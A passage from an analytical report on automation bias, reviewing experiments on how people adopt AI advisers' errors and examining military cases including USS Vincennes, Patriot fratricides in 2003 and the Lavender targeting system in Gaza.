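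Learning the task before using the AI did not protect people from its errors. In the third experiment, participants who began without help got 7 percent of the critical images wrong, then 37 percent once they had the AI's advice. Those who began with the AI got 37 percent wrong with it and 33 percent after it was removed, a drop that was not statistically significant. About 81 percent of participants in this experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the advice, so noticing that a system errs is evidently not enough to stop people from copying its errors.

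Both rounds were part of one short experiment on invented images, so the results don't show whether the habit would last a week. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a case from real practice, studied by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. They seemed to have guessed the model's criteria and adopted them.

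Military analysts who have worked with a skewed system for a year may keep its bias after it is replaced. They are also the people most likely to check the new system's output, so replacing the system and having people review it are both weaker safeguards. If the old system treated groups of men outdoors as suspicious, its former users could approve the same mistake from the new one, or dismiss a correct result because it looks wrong to them.

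### From human bias to machine bias and back

Analysts' decisions can also become training data, so their errors can feed back into the model. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained on slightly biased judgments. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition model trained on those answers chose "sad" for 65 percent of new groups.

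The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If labels are random except that 53 percent of them are "sad", the faces don't help the model predict the labels, so it does best by answering "sad" every time, which matches 53 percent of them. A model that Glickman and Sharot trained on such labels did that. When they instead used accurate labels and switched enough of them to reach 53 percent "sad", the model answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. The volunteers' own labels, which were 63 percent accurate, fell between the two. Random labelling mistakes can therefore make a model exaggerate a slight bias in its labels. Analysts labelling blurred drone footage could both make random mistakes and lean slightly towards one answer.

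A new group then did the task with the model. Each person gave an answer, saw the model's, and could change their own. When the two differed, people changed their answer about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers, given before they saw the model's, drifted towards its bias. They chose "sad" 49.9 percent of the time before working with the model and 61.4 percent of the time by the last block of trials.

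The bias did not grow when people learned from other people instead. Of two further groups, one saw the AI's answers labelled as a person's, and the other saw people's answers labelled as an AI's. Both groups became more biased, but less so than people who knew they were working with the AI. Both the AI's consistency and its reputation therefore seem to matter. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the AI on the second group's answers, so the experiment does not show how far the bias would grow over several rounds. People who worked with an accurate AI, by contrast, became more accurate.

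People's prejudices can make them more likely to accept some errors than others. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a legal article on automated decisions, notes a concern about selective adherence, in which people follow automated advice when it fits their stereotypes. If a system wrongly flags 10 percent of the people it assesses in each of two communities, a test of the software alone would show equal error rates. But if an officer accepts 70 percent of the wrong flags in a community he distrusts and 30 percent in the other, he wrongly lists 7 percent of the people assessed in the first community and 3 percent in the second.

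### Language models and time limits

Most of this research predates chatbots, which give reasons with their answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely but found no study that tested this directly. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint, Shaw and Nave (2026) show that people readily adopt a language model's wrong answers, but their experiments don't compare fluent advice with plain advice.

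Participants answered seven puzzles, each of which had a tempting wrong answer and a right one that took a little thought. Some could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation. The first study had 359 participants. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

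The 79.8 percent overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles, while those with access to it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. Access to a wrong chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and access to a right one raised it by about 25. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 percent, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. That could mislead a commander who judges a brief by how sure the staff officer sounds.

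In the second study, 485 people worked on puzzles, some with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent on the puzzles that people had to solve alone. But it did not make those who consulted the chatbot more likely to follow its wrong answers. They followed 74.6 percent of them without the limit and 72.3 percent with it.

In an analysis that pooled all three studies, time pressure roughly tripled the odds of following a wrong answer, which seems to contradict this. But those odds compare people who followed the chatbot's wrong answer with people who rejected it *and* found the right one. Under time pressure, more people rejected the wrong answer without finding the right one. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a plausible range from almost no effect to a nearly tenfold increase. Together, the results suggest that time pressure mainly makes it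 harder for people to work out an alternative. An officer with 30 seconds may distrust the word "launcher" and still have no time to find out what the vehicle is.

Time pressure also strengthens the case for relying on automated advice. With a time limit, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3 percent of puzzles when it was set to be right and 12.1 percent when it was set to be wrong, while people who rarely or never consulted it solved 34.0 percent. Frequent users would therefore solve more puzzles than the others if the chatbot were right more than about 37 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent without a time limit. These estimates are rough because people chose whether to use the chatbot. They suggest that a hurried staff can gain on average from quite poor advice, but will do much worse when the advice is wrong than it would have done without it.

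### What weakens the effect

Money and immediate feedback together helped people reject wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's third study, which had 450 participants. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. In the formula's terms, *f* and *u* both fell, which general suspicion of the machine would not achieve. These participants still accepted most of the wrong answers, and the study did not separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

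Evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, reports that making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy can reduce the bias in flight simulations. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. An order making an officer formally responsible for a target might therefore change little about how the officer checks it.

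Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omissions. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor showing the word "Verify" on the screen significantly reduced either kind of error.

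Adding a second crew member did not help either, as pairs made about as many errors as people flying alone. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, so they were not dedicated checkers, but a second officer in a busy headquarters seldom is. This weakness differs from that of two reviewers sharing a bad database, because the co-pilots had an accurate map and gauges in front of them.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning also reduces the bias people acquire from a faulty system. Warnings are easy to give, but they could make officers doubt everything, which would raise *u* in the formula along with the number of mistakes officers catch. Shaw and Nave cite earlier research that found algorithm aversion in people who had seen an algorithm err, as well as research in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human's. A training course that corrects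 one of these reactions can produce the other.

### Students, clinicians and staff officers

The students in these experiments were not very good substitutes for staff officers because they had little training in the task, little to lose, and no commander waiting for an answer. Some experiments also made errors unusually common. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the supposed mammogram software was wrong in 30 percent of the later cases. Users of a real system that fails less often might be less alert.

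Participants in the student experiments could check the automated advice by looking at an accurate gauge, counting the cells or working out the puzzle. An officer may have no comparable way to check a risk score that combines phone records and travel patterns. Lyell and Coiera's finding about tasks that are hard to verify suggests that automation bias could be at least as common with such scores as it was in the experiments.

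Clinicians are a closer comparison for commanders because they are trained professionals who interpret ambiguous evidence and answer for the result. They also make these errors outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10 percent of cases, this led to unnecessary drugs. The clinicians' acceptance rate is far below the 80 percent for the chatbot's wrong answers, but it would be a mistake to apply either figure to a military headquarters, because the rate depends on the task, the user's skill and how visible the error is.

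Doctors also get feedback on their mistakes that officers often lack. A biopsy or a patient's recovery can reveal a wrong diagnosis, and Shaw and Nave's results suggest that such feedback helps people reject bad advice. After a strike, the record may list everyone killed as a combatant, which would lead an officer who accepted a mistaken nomination to believe it was correct. Officers have training and procedures that students lack, but only experiments on military tasks, such as identifying aircraft or deciding whether to use force, can show how much difference those make.

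## What experiments on military tasks show

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. Participants first practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then completed ten harder rounds, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each picture.

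In most of these rounds, participants then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still undergoing testing and training. They chose at random whether the advice was correct, so an adviser's credentials did not predict its accuracy.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, but this understates how often they deferred to the adviser. There were only two possible answers, so random advice matches a person's first answer about half the time. If people switched only when the adviser disagreed, they switched in about 46 percent of disagreements.

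### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it too much. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They combined scores for each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. This rate rose to a peak of 25 percent as index scores increased, then fell to 16 percent at the top.

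These rates cover every change of answer, including those that corrected a mistake, so a higher rate does not by itself mean more automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn also measured the share of changes that corrected a mistake. Among people who did badly during practice, that share rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased. Someone whose first answers are right half the time would score 50 percent by switching whenever the advice differed from their own answer. Those who knew more about AI were therefore better at telling good advice from bad.

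The evidence for the fall at the top of the index is weaker. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and nobody scored above 0.9. Horowitz and Kahn's published coefficients put the peak at about 0.42 and give 16 percent only at a score of 1, which no participant had. For the highest scores in the sample, they give about 19 percent, nearly the same as for people with no AI background. The experiment supports a modest rise in reliance among people who know something about AI. It provides much less evidence about experts, because so few took part. Only 25 of some 9,000 people answered both of the quiz questions about AI correctly.

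Most participants were also poor at recognising aircraft. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so some of their deference was sensible. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. In harder rounds, which gave participants less time and hid more of the aircraft, they changed their answers after AI advice more often, by about 3.5 percentage points.

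### Cadets and civilians

In 2025 researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from Horowitz and Kahn's survey, all aged 25 or under with some university education. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which enough of the aircraft was visible for people to work out the right answer themselves.

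| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Average score on the AI background index | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

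The two sets of figures for following wrong advice differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the rounds analysed, while the 8.3 and 18.2 percent apply only to rounds in which the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong about half the time, so leaving out the rounds in which it was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice, roughly doubles both figures. The second pair also comes from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex.

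The second pair is a closer measure of how often people accept a bad recommendation. It still leaves out people whose first answer was wrong and who kept it because the AI agreed, since the researchers counted only people who switched.

The researchers concluded from the similar figures for correct advice, 44.4 and 45.1 percent, that cadets were as reluctant as civilians to accept good advice. The counts behind those figures make this doubtful. The AI would have been right in about 258 of the 516 cadet rounds. If cadets were right 77 percent of the time before they saw its advice, as they were during practice, the AI confirmed their answer in about 200 of those 258 rounds. That leaves about 60 rounds in which cadets could have rejected correct advice, but the researchers counted 229 rejections.

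The study probably counted advice as followed only when a cadet switched to it. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. All 229 could be real rejections only if the cadets' first answers were wrong in almost 90 percent of the rounds in which the AI was right. The two groups may differ a good deal in how often they reject good advice, but these figures cannot show whether they do.

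The published rates of switching also conflict. In the summary tables, cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of rounds with advice and civilians in 23 percent, but the discussion gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent without explaining the difference. Cadets switched much less often than civilians in both sets of figures, though the actual rates are unclear.

### Whether training explains the gap

The West Point researchers read their results as initial evidence that military education and training in AI can reduce automation bias, although they leave the cause of the difference to future work. The adjusted gap is large, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two groups, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, do not overlap. But the researchers did not assign the training at random. West Point selects its students, who may have been more careful or more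 motivated than other people their age before they arrived. The civilians also came from nine countries, and 43 percent of them were men, compared with 72 percent of the cadets.

The three years between the surveys also matter. The researchers argue that recognising an aircraft does not depend on the year and that most people still know little about AI, but they also attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022. A civilian student in 2025 may have noticed many chatbot mistakes without any military education. A new civilian sample from 2025 would be an inexpensive way to settle whether the timing affected the results.

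Skill at the task is another possible cause. The civilians' practice score of 52 percent is barely better than guessing, and someone who has guessed has little reason to defend the answer. The cadets mostly knew how to tell the aircraft apart. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, and the scores did not significantly predict errors, which counts against this explanation. However, five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, and the cadets' result is based on only 20 errors.

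The same model casts doubt on the view that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. Once the researchers separated cadets from civilians, people who had more AI background or trusted AI less were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Something about the West Point group made a difference, but it may have been general military training, the way cadets are selected, or the care they take over a test at their own academy. To find out whether AI training works, an academy could give it to a randomly chosen half of a class before the experiment and to the other half afterwards.

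Cadets paid more attention than civilians to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had extensive testing and training and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing.

The researchers see this as a sign of well-founded trust, and it is a sensible response to the information. But in the experiment the description was no guide to accuracy, because well-tested and untested advisers were right equally often. A cadet who follows such descriptions depends on whoever wrote them. An officer with the same habit would have relied heavily on the Air Force targeting program whose apparent success rate was far above its real one. The West Point researchers also worry that standing procedures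 could direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would come from the organisation's decision, so training individual operators to be sceptical might do little to prevent them.

### Random advice on whether to kill

People defer much more when they have no way to check. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people play a drone operator in 12 trials. Each trial showed eight images one after another, for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on every image marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether the symbol had marked enemies or civilians.

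A robot then gave its own opinion, and the participant could change the identification before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time. It had introduced itself as fallible, and the researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The researchers ran the experiment once in a laboratory, with people from a university, and once online.

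| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about killing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Right before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last online figure is odd. If people had given way to the robot 67.3 percent of the time, regardless of whether they had been right, about 45 percent of their final answers would have been correct. Holbrook and colleagues report that people kept right answers more often than wrong ones, so the figure should be above 45 percent. The robot clearly made people less accurate in both experiments, but the size of the drop online is uncertain.

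Holbrook and colleagues describe participants as dramatically disposed to overtrust AI, and suggest that they could have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty. That inference would have been difficult, because someone who was right 65 percent of the time and believed the robot was right 90 percent of the time would expect to disagree with it in four or five of the 12 trials. The robot disagreed in six, and nobody told participants afterwards who had been right.

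Online participants rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Following the robot was reasonable given that belief, but they had no evidence for the belief itself. The robot's human appearance contributed little. People gave way to a talking humanoid in 67.9 percent of disagreements, and in 65.1 percent to a machine that displayed its opinion in a text box, which is much more like a staff officer's screen.

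The robot also affected people who did not change their minds. When it agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was random and so no evidence that they were right. An analyst who agrees with the system may therefore brief the commander with more confidence than the analyst would have had alone. Someone who reads only the final brief could not tell how much of that confidence came from the software.

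Participants did take the decision to kill seriously. They were less likely to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so the robot was less likely to talk them into an attack than out of one. Most of them still deferred to the robot.

These rates are much higher than the 3.9 and 9.0 percent from the aircraft task, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. The aircraft rates can be roughly converted to the same basis. If cadets and civilians were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong AI advice contradicted a right answer in about 200 cadet rounds and 410 civilian rounds. Cadets gave way in about 10 percent of those rounds and civilians in about 35 percent. The remaining difference may come from the task. People in the aircraft task could work out what a visible wing shape meant, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants could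 not look again at a symbol that had vanished. That would fit Lyell and Coiera's finding about advice that is hard to verify.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats, and their participants were not drone crews. The experiment is still relevant to a staff that receives a risk score without access to the calls and movements behind it, because that staff is more like the people trying to remember a symbol than the cadets looking at a wing.

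### What officers and cadets say about trust

Serving officers describe themselves as wary of AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the Army adopts a new AI technology during a large war against an equally strong enemy, and rated how much they would trust it. Lushenko varied nine features of the scenarios at random to estimate how much each affected trust.

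On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a human and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 in the scenarios with the most deaths. Whether China or Russia also used the technology made no clear difference. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

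Oversight affected trust almost as much as precision did. Moving from the lowest to the highest precision raised trust by 0.11, and moving from no regulation to international regulation raised it by 0.09 or 0.10. Regulation may well make a system safer, but officers may also trust a system more because it passed an official review, without knowing what the review tested. The cadets responded similarly to advisers with extensive testing.

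Another officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" in strike systems that left no human to hold accountable. The phrase confuses precision with accuracy. In the hypothetical search for fighters, a system that was 95 percent accurate still flagged mostly civilians, so an officer can require high accuracy and still accept a very poor system.

According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, nearly 100 officers gave usable responses, a small sample that was not representative of the US military. It is also somewhat unclear what they were judging. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decision-making, but the scenarios described technologies on the ground, in the air or in space and the casualties they caused. None described a system that drafts plans or ranks targets. In *Trust but verify*, an earlier summary for the Brookings Institution, Lushenko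 (2024) describes the subject as partnership between humans and machines in a hypothetical war, which fits the scenarios better.

Other military groups show similar caution. Lushenko also worked with Robert Sparrow on *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). He reports that cadets, too, did not want to hand decisions over entirely to machines, and that they distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. He also cites research by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers weighed largely the same considerations as the Americans.

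Attitudes are weak evidence of behaviour, however. Officers in the survey read a scenario that included the system's precision and the number of civilians who would die. An officer who receives a target nomination knows neither, and has to judge one recommendation rather than AI in general. The survey did not include any wrong recommendations for officers to catch. Lushenko acknowledges that it also did not reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep.

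*Robots in the moral loop*, which comes closer to an actual decision, compared a robot adviser with a human one in a military dilemma that required weighing the number of deaths against moral principles. Participants often questioned whether the robot understood morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said they had followed the robot blindly. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

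That is reassuring only if people know what influenced them. Someone who adopts the robot's recommendation and then finds a good argument for it would write the same explanation as someone who reached the conclusion alone. The commercial pilots who "remembered" cues that had never appeared were also giving honest accounts. Comparing people's choices before and after the advice, as in the aircraft task, provides better evidence than their explanations.

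### A working staff in combat

None of these experiments observed serving military staff using a real decision-support system under combat pressure. The officers reported attitudes, the cadets identified aircraft in a survey, and civilians decided whether to kill in a simulation. Neither the cadets' 8.3 percent nor the online group's 67.3 percent is therefore a reliable estimate of the error rate in a headquarters.

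These experiments may underestimate how readily people adopt a wrong recommendation, because participants in both the aircraft and drone tasks committed to an answer before they received advice. A Maven operator typically starts with an object that the software has already marked, and someone who has not yet formed a view has nothing to defend. The experiments also could not measure omissions, in which people miss something that the software did not flag. Participants in the aircraft task always had a picture to judge, and they could not revise their answer when no advice came.

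Other differences could work in either direction. The advice was wrong half the time, as in the chatbot study, so participants who noticed this would have done best to ignore the advice. A military staff has to find occasional errors among many good recommendations. Participants also worked alone. A headquarters has lawyers, intelligence officers and planners who may catch each other's mistakes, but they work for a commander who wants targets. The West Point researchers propose experiments with teams, and with sergeants and mid-career officers, who may rely on AI more or less than cadets do.

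The aircraft task created pressure with a seven-second limit and a hidden feature, but nobody was in danger. Real danger might make officers check more carefully or leave them no time to check, and the small rise in switching during the harder rounds does not show which. Exercises could bring researchers closer to an answer. In work on autonomous weapons, researchers have already recorded soldiers using real equipment in the field and rebuilt the terrain and controls as a virtual experiment. To study a decision-support system, they could plant a known number of wrong recommendations among the right ones and count how many of each the staff accepted.

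Combat records cannot easily replace such a test. A log can show that a staff approved 95 of 100 nominations, but that result would be excellent if the five rejected were the only mistakes, and terrible if 40 of the nominations were mistakes. To tell the difference, someone has to establish afterwards who or what was at each site.

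## Four military cases

For a few wartime disasters, investigators or reporters have tried to establish what a system showed its users and what was really there. The best records come from the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose combat system saved its data while the crew mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. For the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team compared the tapes from the ship's Aegis system with the crew's testimony.

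The aircraft had a hostile label before anyone examined it closely, because the American task force's standing orders required ships to identify every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". The crew also knew that Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the inquiry. He thought the captain would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat even if nobody had called it an F-14, because no proof that it was harmless ever came. The rule for counting dead men of military age worked similarly.

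The F-14 label probably came from one reading. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, and an operator queried this one with a device separate from the main radar. The device registered a military code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. But it picked up replies only from a set distance. The operator had set it to the airfield's distance and would have had to change it by hand as the aircraft flew on, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never attached that code to the track, which held only the airliner's own code, a type that both civilian and military aircraft use.

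A crew member then tagged the track "F-14" on a large screen, so officers who looked up saw a colleague's conclusion displayed alongside the ship's measurements. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised that it could. Yet General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that the report became a "positive, authoritative identification" once the crew had entered it in the system.

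Only some of the displays showed that the aircraft was climbing. Many of the operators' consoles, though not all, had a small readout that included altitude, which rose steadily throughout the flight. The four large screens used by the captain and his senior officers showed position, course, speed and the tag, but could not show altitude in real time. Several crew members nevertheless remembered the aircraft as much lower than it was.

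| Distance from the ship | Altitude held by Aegis | Altitude that a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, as the first missile left | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Captain William Rogers was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun, so he relied on his adviser for air defence. The adviser heard shouted reports that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and passed them on as fact. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Crist pointed out that one look at his console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Investigators could not extract a record of what the adviser and the captain had done at their consoles, so this criticism rests on testimony and on what the console would have displayed.

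Investigators never fully explained the reports of a descent. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject or misperceive data that do not fit. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history written for the Navy, explains the reports as a mix-up over track numbers. The airliner was originally track 4474, but Aegis then switched it to 4131, the number that another ship, USS Sides, was using for it. An American jet descending towards its carrier then became 4474. When Rogers asked about 4474, someone gave him correct data for the jet, which was descending at 450 knots.

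The inquiry's timeline partly supports this. An operator briefly selected track 4474 when its speed was 448 knots, and a crew member later recalled the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 385. But 4474 dropped out of the system 40 seconds after being selected, while the reports of descent continued until the missile launch. Cox's explanation therefore fits the first false report better than the last ones.

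The reviewers also disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the issue, since an attacker could have struck from the aircraft's true altitude too, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide.

David Carlson, captain of the less advanced Sides, correctly judged that the aircraft was a civilian airliner. His radar showed a gradual climb, and he detected no emissions typical of an F-14. According to Cox, he did not transmit his judgment because he assumed that the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. An officer on the Vincennes also told Rogers that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. But a sailor who checked the flight schedule had failed to find the flight, partly because it left 27 minutes late and the two airports were in different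 time zones.

The crew misinterpreted the Aegis data, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported in 1988, but the key officers relied on what colleagues said about the data and did not look for themselves. They gave too much weight to one stray machine reading and too little to a long series of correct ones. Although the crew rejected correct information, this was hardly algorithm aversion, because nobody on board seems to have distrusted Aegis.

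Better displays would not have removed every cause. Rogers had crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders, and some Navy officers believed his aggressiveness had created the danger he thought he was facing. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and recommended no punishment.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

In the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence crews made the different mistake of relying on wrong classifications. Their batteries shot down a British and an American fighter in March and April 2003, killing three aircrew. A battery also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which responded by bombing a radar. These details come from Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, which is based on the public summary of a classified report by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary.

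Patriot sorted radar tracks by features such as speed and flight path, using rules written by engineers rather than learned from examples. A British board of inquiry that reported in 2004 examined the loss of the first aircraft, a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Tornado fitted the rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The board found that these rules were very broad, covering missiles from around the world and not just those that Iraq might have had.

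The Tornado's transponder was probably not working, and the battery had no direct link to its headquarters because its communications equipment had not arrived. The crew had about a minute to decide whether a missile was heading for their radar. They accepted the classification and fired, and both airmen died.

The second shootdown involved less of a human decision. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). The system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without intending to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. It killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a Navy F/A-18 that nobody had approved as a target. The people in charge had relied on the system when they left it in a mode that needed no approval, and for those few seconds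 Patriot worked more like an autonomous weapon than a decision aid.

The board concluded that the Patriot batteries had too much autonomy, which had probably contributed to the accidents, and that their crews should play a greater part in choosing targets. SpaceNews reports two further causes from the same summary. Equipment for telling friend from enemy performed poorly, and the military could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. These problems limit how much a greater role for crews could help, because a crew member who has to approve each shot but sees only the same radar track and failed transponder query has little information with which to correct the machine.

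Patriot could misjudge very few aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of its engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the invasion, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. That rate is only approximate, because many aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, so friendly aircraft made up two of their 11 shootdowns, or 18 percent. A crew could therefore see the system classify aircraft correctly for weeks and still have good reason to doubt the rare track that it called a missile.

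A battery that waited for certainty could also have let a real missile through to the troops or town behind it. The board called Patriot's overall performance a "substantial success", and a rule that halved the risk to aircraft could have done more harm than good if it had let several missiles through. The best setting depended on how many missiles Iraq would fire. Planners who expected a heavy attack would reasonably have accepted more automation than the nine missiles justified.

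In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The two systems do similar work, but the Army's doctrine and training encouraged crews to leave more to the machine, while the Navy gave people closer control. An institution can therefore encourage over-reliance, as the West Point researchers also feared. The Vincennes complicates the contrast, because closer human control let its crew act on a mistaken belief that accurate radar data contradicted.

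The military had some warning of the problem. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board's judgement that the underlying deficiency was "not exactly a surprise". The board was puzzled that a robust fix had never attracted enough support.

### Lavender in Gaza, from 2023

Unlike Aegis and Patriot, Lavender reportedly contained a model that had learned from human labels. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender gave most people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

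Developers reportedly trained Lavender on data about known militants so that it would look for people with similar characteristics. A source who had worked with the data team told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. The source described these employees as civil-defence workers and did not consider them militants. If the source is right, the model would have learned to treat some rescue workers' communication patterns as signs of militancy. The sources also said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and people using a militant's former phone.

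The 10 percent error rate reportedly comes from a check early in the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it had identified about 90 percent correctly. The army then authorised much wider use of the system. Applied to 37,000 people, that error rate would mean about 3,700 wrong identifications. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and many people who died were not on any list but were near a target.

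It is also unclear what counted as correct. If the checkers shared the data team's loose definition, they would have counted the identification of a civil-defence worker as correct, as in the earlier example where strike records were checked against themselves. The sources also said commanders lowered the threshold when they wanted more targets, which would probably have raised the share of wrong identifications above the sample's.

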